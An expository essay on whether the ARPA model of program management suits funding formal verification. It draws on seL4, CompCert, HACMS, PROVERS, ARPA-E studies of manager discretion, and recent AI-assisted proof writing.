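# DARPA-style program management as a way to fund formal verification

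## The ARPA model and formal verification in outline

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the part of the US Department of Defense that pays outside researchers to develop risky new technology. It has no laboratories of its own. Its money is spent by about a hundred program managers, who are technical experts on fixed terms. Each program they run is a set of projects that share one stated technical goal and usually end within three to five years. Several other agencies have copied this arrangement, and writers on research policy call it the ARPA model, after DARPA's original name.

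Formal verification is a branch of computer science. Its practitioners prove mathematically that software or hardware meets a precise specification, and a computer checks the proof. DARPA has run several programs in the field.

### A specification, some code and a proof

Testing runs a program on some inputs and looks at the results. A proof covers every input at once. The tutorial for Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, introduces the idea with a method that computes the absolute value of a whole number, so that 3 and −3 both give 3. Slightly rewritten, it looks like this:

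```
method AbsoluteValue(n: int) returns (result: int)
  ensures result >= 0
{
  if n >= 0 { result := n; } else { result := -n; }
}
```

The line that begins with "ensures" is the specification, the precise statement of what the code must do. Here it requires only that the result never be negative. The line between the braces is the code. The proof has two cases. If n is zero or more, the code returns n itself, which is not negative. If n is below zero, the code returns −n, which is positive. These cases cover every whole number, so the specification always holds. Dafny finds this proof automatically, and it will not compile a program whose specification it cannot prove.

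Harder proofs need someone to supply the argument. That person, or often now an AI system, works in a proof assistant, which is software for writing proofs and checking them mechanically. The main ones are Isabelle/HOL, Coq (now Rocq) and Lean. A talk by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), includes a short theorem in Lean about reversing lists. It states that joining two lists and reversing the result gives the same list as reversing each one and joining them in the opposite order. The proof, by induction, shows that the claim holds when the first list is empty, and that it still holds when that list grows by one element. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks the finished proof, and users need to trust only that kernel, however the proof was produced. For instance, a user proves that 3 is odd by supplying a number k such that 3 = 2k + 1. The kernel accepts k = 1 and rejects k = 2.

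### What a proof leaves out

A proof shows that code meets its specification, but the specification can be wrong. Suppose a programmer replaces the body of the method above with a line that always returns 0. Dafny accepts the new version because 0 is not negative, even though the method no longer computes the absolute value. The specification should also require the result to equal either n or −n. Returning 0 for 5 would then fail, and only the absolute value would meet both conditions.

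The trouble is harder to spot in real systems. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) remark in *The HACMS program* that nobody can write down concisely what it means for the core of an operating system to be correct. Better automation doesn't remove the problem. De Moura reports that in early 2026 a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a compression library, to Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original data. He expects AI to write the proofs and the code from now on, while people still read the formal statement and decide whether it is what they meant. They will need to read closely, because the zlib theorem alone would also hold for a library that never made a file smaller.

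The other gap is between mathematical integers and the integers a computer uses. Whole numbers in Dafny have no upper or lower limit, but Java's standard integers run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The lowest has no positive counterpart in that range, so Java's absolute-value function returns it unchanged, still negative. OpenJDK's *add Math.absExact*, a proposal for a safer version of the function, calls this "surprising, but true". The two-case proof above remains valid, but it applies to unlimited integers rather than Java's standard ones.

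A better-known bug, in binary search, went unnoticed by experts for two decades. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle and discarding the half that can't contain the item. Jon Bentley proved a version correct and tested it in his textbook *Programming Pearls*, but Bloch (2006) explained in *Extra, Extra* why it could still fail. The code finds the middle by adding two positions and halving the sum, and in a list of about a billion items or more, the sum can exceed the largest integer the machine can hold. The sum then wraps round to a negative number, an error that a proof modeling the machine's integers would have exposed. Bloch had put the same bug into Java's own library, where it remained for about nine years.

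### seL4 and CompCert

Two verified artefacts dominate discussion of what the field can do. The first, seL4, is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that must run with full control of the hardware while everything else runs with fewer privileges. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved its functional correctness, meaning that the C code always behaves as its specification says. To their knowledge, nobody had done this before for a complete, general-purpose kernel. For some configurations, later proofs also cover the binary code that the processor runs and security properties such as preventing one application from altering another's data without authorization.

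According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs assume that the hardware works, that some 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (in the ARM version) are correct, and that about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a sound initial state. The proof that secrets do not leak excludes timing channels, through which an attacker learns something from how long an operation takes. These are the places to look for faults, and the developers' own defect count supports this. They report no functional-correctness defect in the 10,000 or so verified lines since 2009, but small defects in every class of unverified code. They still run hundreds of tests on every change, some purely to check that the specification matches what they intended.

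CompCert, the second artefact, is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. A faulty compiler can introduce errors into a program whose source code has been proved correct. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy therefore set out to prove in Coq that any code CompCert produces behaves as the source program prescribes. He points out that a compiler that rejected every program would also count as verified under this definition, "although useless". Ordinary testing is needed to check that CompCert compiles the programs people care about.

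Fisher and colleagues recount that the programming-language researcher John Regehr tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and in 2011 reported 325 bugs. A few were in CompCert, in its model of the hardware and in a front end that nobody had yet verified. He found errors in the middle stages of every other compiler, but none in CompCert's. In March 2026 the CompCert project announced that the compiler had qualified for use on critical avionics software in ATR 42/72 aircraft. Much earlier, the existence of seL4 and CompCert had been crucial to DARPA's decision to fund HACMS, a program to build hack-resistant software for vehicles.

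### The four elements of the ARPA model

The Department of Defense founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) on 7 February 1958 in response to the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in October 1957 (Windham and Van Atta 2019, *Introduction*). Its first assignments were space, missile defense and the detection of nuclear tests. NASA, the new civilian agency, soon took over most of the space work. In the 1960s ARPA moved into fields such as materials and computing, where it built the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Congress added "Defense" to the agency's name in 1972, making it DARPA.

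*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) gives the most careful account of what later agencies copied from DARPA. It compares DARPA with ARPA-E, its counterpart in the Department of Energy, and finds four common elements.

Organizational flexibility comes first. Both agencies operate separately from the rest of their departments and have few layers of management. They can hire outside civil service rules, which lets them recruit quickly and pay better. Their managers normally leave after three to five years. The agencies can also write unusual contracts when a standard grant does not fit.

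Under bottom-up program design, the manager chooses the program's topic by looking for a neglected area where a targeted investment could make a difference. The agency may steer this choice a little through hiring, for example by hiring a geologist in the hope of a geothermal program. Programs often have a numerical goal. For example, an ARPA-E program on storing electricity would consider only ideas with a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour.

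Discretion in project selection means that the manager picks the companies, universities and laboratories that do the research, known as performers. Most science funders rank proposals by expert reviewers' scores, which tends to penalize novelty. DARPA's managers can choose projects without outside reviewers. ARPA-E's managers collect reviews but treat them as advice. About half of the projects they chose between 2009 and 2015 would not have been selected on average score alone.

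Academics find the last element, active project management, the strangest. Performers report every quarter, and the manager can change a project's milestones, budget or schedule, or cancel the project. There is evidence against running research this way. Biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, who may change direction as they please, publish more high-impact papers than comparable scientists whose government grants fix their aims in advance. Azoulay and colleagues reply that in the ARPA model the manager does the exploring, by choosing the goal and the mix of projects. The model therefore depends heavily on hiring the right manager.

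### From first workshop to flight test

A program manager typically starts by visiting researchers, holding workshops and refining an idea, which at ARPA-E can take up to 18 months of a three-year contract. The manager then pitches the program to the agency's leaders. At DARPA they judge it by the Heilmeier Catechism, a list of questions from George Heilmeier, the director from 1975 to 1977. The manager has to explain, without jargon, what the program is trying to do, how people do it at present, what is new, who would care, and what the risks, cost and duration are. The manager also has to say what mid-term and final "exams" would show success. The final exam is often a demonstration. If the leaders approve, the manager invites proposals, selects several teams with different approaches, brings them together regularly to present their progress and moves money toward whatever is working.

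Real programs are messier, as the history of Have Blue shows. Cheney and Van Atta (2019) trace that program, which produced the first stealth aircraft, in *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*. The idea came from a Pentagon official, Chuck Myers, who in 1974 described to the deputy director of a DARPA office a combat plane that radar could barely detect. The office gave the job to Ken Perko, a newly recruited program manager who knew the field from the Air Force. Perko asked aircraft makers for ideas. Most proposed slight improvements, but DARPA wanted to reduce visibility to radar by orders of magnitude. DARPA paid for studies anyway. Lockheed, which DARPA had not invited, asked to take part without payment.

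By the summer of 1975 only Lockheed and Northrop had credible designs. Perko and his superiors decided that only a full-scale aircraft in flight would convince anyone, but Heilmeier refused to go ahead unless the Air Force backed the project. The Air Force saw little use for such a plane. It agreed once the Pentagon promised that the money would not come out of existing programs, especially the future F-16. Lockheed built a prototype that flew, and the program ended in 1978. DARPA supported the Air Force's follow-on work until 1981, and that work produced the F-117A.

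So the program that DARPA's admirers cite was not especially bottom-up. It did have a test whose results were hard to dispute, and the director had demanded a future user's consent before the expensive part began.

### A bundle, with variations

Azoulay and colleagues suspect that the four elements work only together. They borrow the idea from the economics of firms, where two practices are complements if adopting one raises the return on the other. All four elements let the program staff make decisions. A manager who backs risky projects against the reviewers' advice needs the power to stop them when they fail, and people with the talent to design a program from scratch will expect to run it too. On this view, an agency that adopted only one or two of the elements would get less than a proportional share of the benefit.

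The argument is plausible, but in 2018 it was only a proposal. According to the paper, nobody had yet studied such interactions in research programs, and evaluating an ARPA agency is difficult because one rare success can make up for many failures. DARPA's history also fits the argument loosely at best, because the agency has not always managed its projects actively.

In the 1960s, under the director Jack Ruina, managers had wide autonomy. They found researchers they believed in, set a broad topic and left much of the rest open. The ARPANET dates from that decade. During the Vietnam War, Congress insisted that military research serve a specific military function. As director, Heilmeier introduced milestones, which are dated technical targets, and "go/no-go" reviews, in which a project that has missed its target can lose its funding. In the 1990s the agency returned to broad calls and trusted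 people. Then Tony Tether, director from 2001 to 2008, revived the go/no-go review and took more control over the choice of programs. The share of DARPA's money that went to university researchers fell by half. Some observers declared the agency dead. *Rethinking the role of the state in technology development* (Fuchs, 2010) argues that they were wrong and that lasting informal institutions among the program managers had gone unnoticed.

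"DARPA-style" can mean patient funding for a good research group, or a contract that lapses if a test fails in month 18. The second could end a team's funding halfway through a long proof. The contrast was never total, since performers had to report quarterly throughout. Windham and Van Atta describe a mixture, with firm technical objectives and milestones that managers adjust as they learn from the research what is possible.

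Formal verification is a poor fit for even the gentler version of the ARPA model. The landmark proofs took specialists years of work, and someone has to repair a proof whenever the code it covers changes. A DARPA program lasts three to five years, and its manager may leave before it ends. It is unclear whether a funder built for short, closely managed programs can get such proofs finished and get anyone to use them.

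## Whether verification is the kind of problem the model suits

Azoulay and colleagues set three conditions for a research area to be "ARPA-ble", or suited to the ARPA model. It needs a mission with measurable goals and sub-goals. Its technology must be early on its S-curve, the typical path on which effort brings slow returns, then fast ones, then diminishing ones. And there must be frictions that stop the market from putting good ideas into use. Verification came close to meeting all three conditions in 2011, shortly before DARPA launched HACMS. By 2026 AI had changed how well it fit them, mostly by making proofs easy to produce.

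### Goals that a manager can measure

Besides a mission, a manager needs a target that projects can hit or miss, like the $100 per kilowatt-hour in ARPA-E's storage program. The BRAIN Initiative of the US National Institutes of Health has a mission to revolutionize our understanding of the human brain, but Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the ARPA model would suit it, because nobody can measure how well scientists understand the brain.

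"Trustworthy software" fails for the same reason, and the headline goal of HACMS was not much better. DARPA's solicitation, *High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012), asked for systems that were functionally correct and had "appropriate safety and security properties", without specifying which ones were appropriate. The goal became usable with a test in which hired experts could attack a system and either succeed or fail. In the slides for DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) Proposers' Day* (2012), an attack succeeded if the attackers ran code of their choice, made sensors report false values or kept the users from completing their mission. This test doesn't need a complete specification, but it covers only the attacks that somebody thinks to try.

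Verified code is easier to count. Wayne calculates in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* that Microsoft's IronFleet project produced 5,000 verified lines in 3.7 person-years, or about four lines a day. A program could set a target of forty. But a line counts as verified however weak its specification is. An absolute-value method that always returns 0 would count if the specification required only that the result not be negative. A team under pressure to reach forty lines a day would pick easy code and weak specifications.

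The choice of unit can also determine who looks best. In *Vero* (2026), AI agents tried to build whole repositories of verified code, each of which had to meet many specifications. The costs below are partly estimated, but the gaps are large.

| Agent | Total cost | Repositories finished | Cost per finished repository | Cost per specification met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | $2,865 | 27 | $106 | $1.21 |
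| GPT-5.5, medium effort | $928 | 2 | $464 | $0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $633 | 2 | $317 | $0.50 |

The weaker agents seem cheap per specification because they meet the easy ones, but they almost never finish a repository. A manager who rewarded teams for each specification met would move money toward teams that leave the hard ones undone.

PROVERS is a later DARPA program meant to let ordinary engineers maintain verified software. One of its metrics is the share of proof lines that people must change by hand after a software update, according to DARPA's *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS) Frequently Asked Questions* (2023). DARPA had some reason to think the share could be small. Over a year at Amazon, proof engineers had to step in for only three of 956 code changes to an encryption library, and automatic repair handled the rest. A prospective performer objected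 that the percentage would vary hugely with the change and the proof system. DARPA replied that the number was meaningful because it reflected how much scarce expert labor the automation saved. This reply doesn't explain how to compare two teams working on different systems.

### Systems that nobody can specify

Most of these measures assume that a specification exists. Mike Dodds, who has spent years scoping projects for the verification company Galois, argues in the company's *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025) that most systems don't have one, and that often nobody could write one. He separates work that is difficult from work that is merely expensive. Verifying GCC, a widely used compiler, would be extremely expensive, but CompCert shows how to do it. Verifying a web browser is difficult because nobody can state precisely what a browser is supposed to do.

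Dodds says a useful specification is mathematically clean and describes what happens at a clear boundary between the system and everything else. Designers and users agree on it, and it changes little when the system does. Compilers, microkernels, parsers and cryptographic libraries fit this description, and they are also the field's successes. For other systems, clients he asked for a specification have given him a two-slide presentation or 7,000 pages of requirements in loosely structured prose. When his team found that the system contradicted the document, the client would say that the mismatch didn't matter, or that they had changed that part six months ago.

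Under DARPA's SafeDocs project, Galois spent several years on a formal specification of PDF. The format looked promising because it has a well-maintained standard and examples are easy to collect. But users blame the PDF reader when a file won't open, so every reader silently repairs faulty files, each in a slightly different way. Most files in a large collection were neither clearly valid nor clearly bad. In the end, the specification didn't match what PDF readers actually do or settle what they should do.

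This limits the milestones a manager can set. A manager can avoid the problem by working only on systems that already have good specifications. PROVERS leaned towards this approach, as DARPA's ideal test system would come with a rich set of security and safety requirements, many of them already verified. But Dodds considers such systems "a tiny and very unrepresentative niche".

A manager can also settle for narrower properties. Wayne points out that developers may not know exactly what customers want, but they can safely assume that nobody wants crashes or security holes. "This code never writes outside its own memory" is a sensible requirement for almost any software, and a tool can check it. Dodds would probably not object, since he accepts that most systems follow some formal specification in their core functions. Milestones like this are workable, but meeting them guarantees much less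 than functional correctness.

The specification itself works poorly as a milestone. No proof can show that a specification is the one people wanted, so someone has to judge, and with PDF there was no consensus to judge by. The mission condition therefore holds for the parts of verification where people already agree on what counts as correct, and for simple safety properties almost everywhere, but not for the software most people use as a whole.

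### An old field with new tools

Formal verification already looked like an old field in 2011. Wayne dates the first automatic theorem prover to 1967, and researchers were using such tools on software by the early 1970s. Azoulay and colleagues think the ARPA model is a poor fit for extending an established technology, so DARPA needed some reason to believe that returns from verification were about to rise.

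Part of its case rested on SAT solvers. SAT, short for Boolean satisfiability, is the problem of assigning true or false to each variable in a logical formula so that the formula is true. For example, "(A or B) and not A" is true when A is false and B is true. A formula with 100 variables has 2^100 possible combinations, about 10^30, so a solver needs shortcuts to avoid trying them all.

Many questions about code reduce to SAT. Java's absolute-value function from the previous section, for example, takes a 32-bit input, and each bit can be a variable. An engineer writes a formula that is true exactly when the function returns a negative number, and the solver looks for values that satisfy it. It would find the lowest integer, the input that triggers the bug. If the engineer fixed the function and the solver then showed that no solution exists, that would prove that the function returns no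 negative number for any of its 4.3 billion inputs.

Fisher and colleagues cite an experiment by Daniel Le Berre and others, who ran the winning solvers from competitions between 2002 and 2011 on the same 2011-era machine. The best solver of 2002 needed about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 of the test problems, and the best of 2011 needed 40 seconds. That is a 25-fold improvement, though Fisher and colleagues call it two orders of magnitude, which would be 100-fold. It is still impressive because it came entirely from better software, and faster processors provided a further gain.

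DARPA's slides presented the same graph under the heading "critical enablers". The graph is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because SAT solvers were not obviously at an early stage of development. In *The SAT Museum* (2023), Biere, Fleury and colleagues ran winning solvers from 1992 to 2022 on identical hardware and found mostly slow yearly progress, with a jump every three to five years. One of the largest jumps came around 2006, when solvers began to simplify formulas before searching. The paper was a reply to researchers who held that there had been no major breakthrough in close to two decades. Biere and colleagues, who admit to a stake in the competitions, make a good case that progress continued, but neither side describes a technology that was just getting started in 2011.

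Another problem is that people built the proofs for seL4 and CompCert, the two artefacts that gave DARPA confidence, in Isabelle/HOL and Coq rather than with SAT solvers. Another passage on the same slide is more relevant to such proofs. It quotes Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 proof, on how much effort in early projects had gone into tools, models of programming languages and libraries of basic proofs, which later projects could reuse. Fisher and colleagues similarly say that researchers once had to invent their tools while using them, but that by the 2010s outsiders could pick up documented ones.

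The better argument is that the young technology in 2011 was building whole systems from verified parts. The parts existed, few people had tried to combine them, and there was plenty of room to improve, so this work fits the definition. But the definition is loose, since a manager can make most old fields look young by considering only their newest activity.

### Where the curve stands in 2026

AI has since advanced proof writing considerably. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) lists earlier systems tested on theorems from CompCert. One proved 19.4% of 501 theorems in 2020, and another proved 48.3% of a smaller subset in 2024. The paper finds that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex now do better than systems built specifically for proofs. In *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, Yao, Holzer and colleagues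 (2026) solved every problem on two of their five benchmarks and focused on cost. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) estimates that the cost of this level of assurance has fallen by a factor of roughly 20 to 40 for a collection of security software.

These gains are typical of the steep middle of an S-curve, and results on some benchmarks are approaching the maximum. A public funder can still buy a lot of verified software at these prices. It has less reason to run a program on proof search in general, because AI companies are already improving the agents that do it. The case for a program on proof repair may be weakening for the same reason. DARPA's *Proof Engineering, Adaptation, Repair, and Learning for Software*, an exploratory effort that has now ended, aimed to make keeping a proof up to date about as much work as maintaining the software, which was ambitious when experts did the repairs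 by hand.

Specification is further behind. Dodds predicted that if proofs became easy to produce, people would quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck, because "even Claude can't tell us what to want". In September 2025, researchers met at Dagstuhl, a German center for computer-science seminars, to identify the foundational problems of "specification engineering" and draw up a roadmap.

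AI also helps with writing specifications, up to a point. *SpecAgent* (2026) describes agents that write specifications for C code in a form that the verification tool Frama-C can check. They take about 28 minutes per program, which the paper contrasts with five months of manual work to specify and verify a parser for security certificates. That parser was a real project, though, and presumably much harder than an average test program. A more basic worry is that a specification drafted from existing code may record a mistake in the code as a requirement, in which case the proof will succeed despite the mistake.

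So the youngest part of the field in 2026 is also the part where a manager would find it hardest to set a numerical target. Azoulay and colleagues want a field to be young and to allow such targets. In 2011, verification met both conditions, at least for small systems with clear boundaries.

### Why correctness is hard to sell

Governments usually justify paying for research by arguing that a firm can't capture all the benefit of what it discovers. Azoulay and colleagues add that markets can fail later, between a working idea and its widespread use. Energy and defense lack the well-established path found in pharmaceuticals, where a start-up takes a drug through early trials and a larger company buys it.

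The benefits of verification are unusually hard to observe because they are attacks that fail and crashes that don't happen. The buyer who paid for a proof will never have a list of them. Two versions of a flight controller, one proved correct and one not, can behave identically in a demonstration. Fisher and colleagues concede that the security cost of flawed software is very hard to measure, because it depends on an intelligent adversary rather than on random failures.

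Reading the proof doesn't help the buyer much. In Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, Dodds writes that a project may produce a thousand-line theorem that the client can't understand. For one Amazon cryptographic library, Galois wrote 30 or 40 caveats explaining what the proofs did and did not cover. Caveats tend to disappear as news of a result travels up through a company, until the public relations team announces that the system has no bugs and somebody finds one a few months later.

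Verification is also hard to sell because most of the benefit arrives only when the main theorem is finished. After a few months, a modest sum may have bought the client only some definitions, whereas more tests would have found bugs in the first week. This looks like a gap that a patient public funder could fill, although a funder that cancels projects at month 18 faces a milder form of the same problem.

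Yet Dodds doesn't think buyers are making a mistake. He recalls a maker of high-assurance systems that had no interest in better reliability because it neither won nor lost sales on it. The company did want relief from compliance testing, which required its engineers to write millions of tests by hand. Wayne argues that getting software 99% correct is far cheaper than proving it correct, and that full proof would be a waste of money for most of the industry. If they are right, the low demand for verification is mostly a sensible response to its price, and there is no friction to explain.

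That holds only as long as the people who decide also bear the losses, and often they don't. Fisher and colleagues note that society has not traditionally held software authors responsible for flaws in their code, and that verification might become a very good investment if some industries had to pay for the damage. Where a company does carry the risk, it sometimes pays for proofs unprompted, as Amazon did for its cryptography. Facebook adopted Infer, a tool that proves only weak properties but checks most code changes in under ten minutes. A DARPA program would add little in such cases. The case for public money is strongest where a failure would do serious harm, mostly to people other than the developer.

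The Pentagon is an unusual software customer because it bears the loss if an enemy takes over a military helicopter, and it can require proofs in its contracts. But private firms invest too little in national security because it is a public good, and secrecy rules may stop a supplier from selling the same product elsewhere. The Pentagon also cannot change the whole market, since it now accounts for a very small fraction of the demand for computing. The HACMS managers hoped to get around this through procurement. If military contracts required proofs, companies would develop the skills to supply them, and the same companies would then make safer pacemakers and insulin pumps.

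DARPA has been more willing to work on the cost of proofs than on the demand for them. A prospective performer on its PROVERS program quoted a government audit report, "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it", and asked whether the program would address this. DARPA answered that it was making formal methods more accessible, not writing contract language. AI has now cut the cost of proofs much further than the program's planners could have counted on. It may also raise demand, because companies are shipping AI-written code that looks right but comes with no assurance that it is, though the client still has to understand the theorem being proved.

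### The research underneath

Another objection is that the deepest work in verification is basic research, which Azoulay and colleagues place outside the ARPA model because its sub-goals are hard to define. This work included inventing proof assistants and logics for reasoning about code, and working out semantics, the mathematical definitions of what each construct in a programming language does. It is hard to imagine a sensible go/no-go review for the early design of the proof assistant Coq, for example.

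The usual reply is that programs can fund applied work that builds on basic research, which is roughly what HACMS did. Other funders had paid for seL4 and CompCert as research, and DARPA then paid teams to put seL4 and a set of newer tools into vehicles. DARPA's budget also doesn't separate basic from applied research very sharply. The first phase of PROVERS used money from budget category 6.1, which the Pentagon reserves for basic research, and the later phases used 6.2, for applied research. Azoulay and colleagues accept that a project may advance basic science if the technology requires it, so long as understanding is not the goal.

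The reply works if someone else keeps paying for the bottom layer, and parts of that layer have no natural sponsor. Fisher and colleagues cite mathematical models of common processors and of the interfaces between programs and operating systems. These models are laborious to build, and a flaw in one can invalidate every proof that relies on it, as happened with CompCert's model of the hardware. Many projects would benefit from a good model, but few could justify paying for it alone. This work might suit an ARPA program better than one would expect of foundational work, because engineers can run a model against the real chip and count the disagreements. They can't test a new logic this way, and its uses may not become clear until long after the program manager has left.

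## The program manager's powers and their limits

A DARPA program manager decides what a program is for, who works on it and who gets more money after each phase.

### What the manager decides

Piore, Colatat and Reynolds, in *NSF and DARPA as Models for Research Funding*, describe the job based on interviews with 22 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and 12 current or former managers and officials at funding agencies. A DARPA manager usually arrives with a technology in mind and often spends a year or more preparing a program around it. DARPA's leaders partly limit the choice of topic, because the director sets the broad agenda and the office heads recruit managers whose ideas fit it. A verification program therefore needs a manager who wants to run it and an office head who will recruit that manager.

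A manager's reasons for choosing a team can be personal. Azoulay and colleagues give the example of Robert Taylor, who awarded the ARPANET contract to a team he had helped assemble rather than to Raytheon, a large contractor, because he thought the team was a better "cultural fit".

A manager can also shape teams without naming anyone. One manager Fuchs interviewed wanted start-ups and universities to work with big manufacturers on optical links inside chips. He required every device to be compatible with the processes of commercial chip factories, and the applicants found the right partners without being told whom to work with.

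Once work begins, the contract gives the manager leverage. DARPA often sets performance targets that nobody really expects a team to meet, because missing them starts a useful discussion of the obstacles. But a team that is missing its targets has little protection, and the agency can end its funding for almost any reason. The MIT researchers believed that Tony Tether had canceled contracts when his budget shrank, whatever the quality of the work. The cancellations hurt professors who were paying doctoral students from the contracts, and several told Piore and colleagues that they now avoid depending on one agency. If a verification group loses a student this way, it may lose the only person who understands a half-built proof.

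In *Know when to fold 'em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) used ARPA-E's internal records to study how program managers use these powers. The managers often changed projects, mostly by moving deadlines, and reacted more to bad results than to good ones. Projects that lost time or money produced fewer early results than other projects of similar final size. The managers may have identified weak projects, or the cuts themselves may have reduced the results, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

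### Do managers choose better than reviewers?

ARPA-E is a good place to test managers' judgment because it collects reviewers' scores but lets its program directors overrule them. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2024) examined 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. For each program, they calculated a cut-off that a panel might have used. In a program on batteries for electric cars, for example, the director funded nine of 74 proposals, so the cut-off was the ninth-highest average score. Of the 165 completed projects, 55% had scored below their program's cut-off.

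The directors did take the reviews into account. If they had ignored them, about 69% of the projects would have fallen below the line. An extra point on the five-point scale was associated with a 19-percentage-point higher chance of funding, compared with 47 points under strict ranking. Directors favored proposals that at least one reviewer had rated highly, and a second, hostile review did little to lower a proposal's chances. They also favored proposals that reviewers called "creative". For a proposal with three reviewers, each reviewer who used the word was associated with a chance of funding about 13 points higher than that of a proposal with the same average score. Only 2% of reviews contained the word, so this finding rests on few cases.

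By early 2016 the low-scoring projects had done about as well as the others on publications, patent applications and signs of commercial interest. Two of the 15 main comparisons favored the high scorers, which is roughly what chance would produce at the loosest threshold the paper uses. But the sample is small, and the estimate for publications is compatible with low scorers being anywhere from 20 percentage points less likely to publish to 9 points more likely.

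A more serious problem is that nobody knows what the high-scoring proposals that directors rejected would have achieved. The fair test would compare them with the low-scoring proposals funded in their place, but ARPA-E has results only for projects it funded. Goldstein and Kearney acknowledge this. Their data support a narrower conclusion, that discretion gave the agency a riskier and more creative set of projects without visibly worse short-term results.

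It is also unclear whether an agency needs powerful managers to get such a set. An MIT professor who had served on review panels for the National Science Foundation, a large US funder of academic science, told Piore and colleagues that the panels chose cautiously because of their instructions. He said the same people could pick out risky, original work if asked to. He may well be right, since agencies rarely test changes like this under controlled conditions.

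### Introductions and early money

A program manager's work before any formal competition may matter more than choosing among proposals. Fuchs interviewed about fifty people involved in four chip technologies that one DARPA office had supported between 1992 and 2008, and found that the managers did a lot of this early work. In one case Jason Woo, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, showed a manager a graph of how an electrical property of silicon changed when he mixed in germanium. The graph had two points. The manager replied that "two dots don't make a program", and Woo faxed him a third the next day. The manager sent Woo a small sum. He also called a researcher at IBM, learned that a group there was looking at the same effect, and gave it about $2 million.

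DARPA then held workshops where these rivals had to present their work to each other. Star scientists tend to guard their early ideas, so the manager may have been the only person who knew what all of them were doing. IBM also took DARPA's interest as a reason to spend its own money.

Interviews are good at uncovering this kind of influence, which leaves no trace in patents or joint papers, but they can't show how much it mattered. Two of the four technologies Fuchs studied had gone into mainstream chip production, but all four had DARPA's support, so she had no similar technology developed without it for comparison. A professor she met, who had attended a later workshop, complained that the companies there were "all doing the same thing".

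*An organizational perspective to funding science* (Colatat, 2015) uses inventions disclosed to MIT's licensing office to match DARPA-funded collaborations with similar ones that had other funding. DARPA-funded research was at least 6.0 percentage points more likely to involve new collaborations, which fits Fuchs's account well. But matching accounts only for differences recorded in the data. If managers tend to pick researchers who already like working with new people, some of the 6 points comes from whom the managers chose rather than from introductions they made. New collaborations are also not necessarily productive, and the result may not carry over to formal verification, because few proofs begin as invention disclosures.

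DARPA has made better evidence hard to get by refusing to give Piore and colleagues the data they needed to draw a random sample of its researchers. It held that the only proper measure of its work is its contribution to the armed forces. Piore and colleagues point out that this contribution is notoriously difficult to define.

### Kathleen Fisher and her successors at HACMS

The manager most closely associated with verification is Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist at Tufts University who went to DARPA and started HACMS. John Launchbury and then Raymond Richards ran the program after her. She was back at Tufts by 2017, when the three published their account of HACMS. She later returned to DARPA to direct its Information Innovation Office, which runs PROVERS. She now heads the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British agency modeled on DARPA, where she chooses the people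 who run programs.

A change of manager at HACMS was almost unavoidable. The program had three 18-month phases, or four and a half years in all. With a year beforehand to develop the idea, even a manager who served a full five-year term would have left before the end.

Fisher and colleagues don't discuss how the handovers affected the work, and they would not be neutral judges because they were the managers involved. From the outside, the plan appears to have survived. Hired attackers tested the vehicles at the end of each phase, and one helicopter flight test took place 18 months earlier than planned. This is only one program, but it is some evidence that a program can outlive the tenure of the person who conceived it.

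The tests probably helped, because a successor needs much of the original manager's knowledge to judge whether a team is making progress on a proof, but anyone can understand a report that the attackers failed to get in. Launchbury also knew the work firsthand. He was a founder of Galois, which created new programming languages for the program's test drone, and he had co-written a 2014 paper about those languages.

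Outside consulting firms provide some of DARPA's continuity. Their staff train new managers and advise them throughout their terms, and some are former managers themselves. Piore and colleagues find this strange, since employees in most organizations stay longer than temporary workers. They suspect that DARPA is less flexible than its reputation suggests. A consultant can explain to a newcomer how to run a review or change a contract, but far fewer people can explain why a proof has been stuck for six months.

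### After the manager leaves

The timing is tighter at ARPA-E, where designing a program can use up half of a director's contract. Projects then typically run for three years, so the director may leave halfway through them unless the agency renews the contract.

Azoulay and colleagues worry that this weakens accountability, because a program's success or failure may not affect the manager's next job. In verification, it can take particularly long to learn whether a program succeeded. A manager can leave with a good demonstration and a finished proof, and it may take years to find out whether anyone kept the proof up to date as the code changed.

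Goldstein and Kearney see an advantage in short terms. People who can't make a career at the agency have less reason to play it safe. Turnover may also help with failing projects, since a new manager has less pride invested in them. But a sound proof effort can look like a failing one for a long time. A new manager who inherits a project with two years of preparation and no main theorem has to decide whether it is sound or failing, usually knowing less about the team than the person who chose it. ARIA faced such a handover in 2026, when Safeguarded AI, a programme that set out to obtain mathematical guarantees about AI systems, changed directors.

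Azoulay and colleagues note that reputation is an informal check on managers. The technical community they come from will remember how they performed, and a good reputation can lead to senior jobs. This check should be strong in a field as small as verification, but it is partly counterproductive. Managers who expect to return to the field have good reason to treat its researchers fairly, but less reason to cancel the project of someone who may later review their papers or sit on a hiring committee.

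### Fewer than 5,000 experts

Fisher and colleagues cite a study that put the number of formal-methods experts worldwide at under 5,000 in 2006. They mention that universities had since begun teaching proof assistants to undergraduates. AI systems also now do much of the proof writing. But a program manager has to judge which goals are worth pursuing and which groups can achieve them, and the number of people qualified to do that has surely grown more slowly than the number of proofs.

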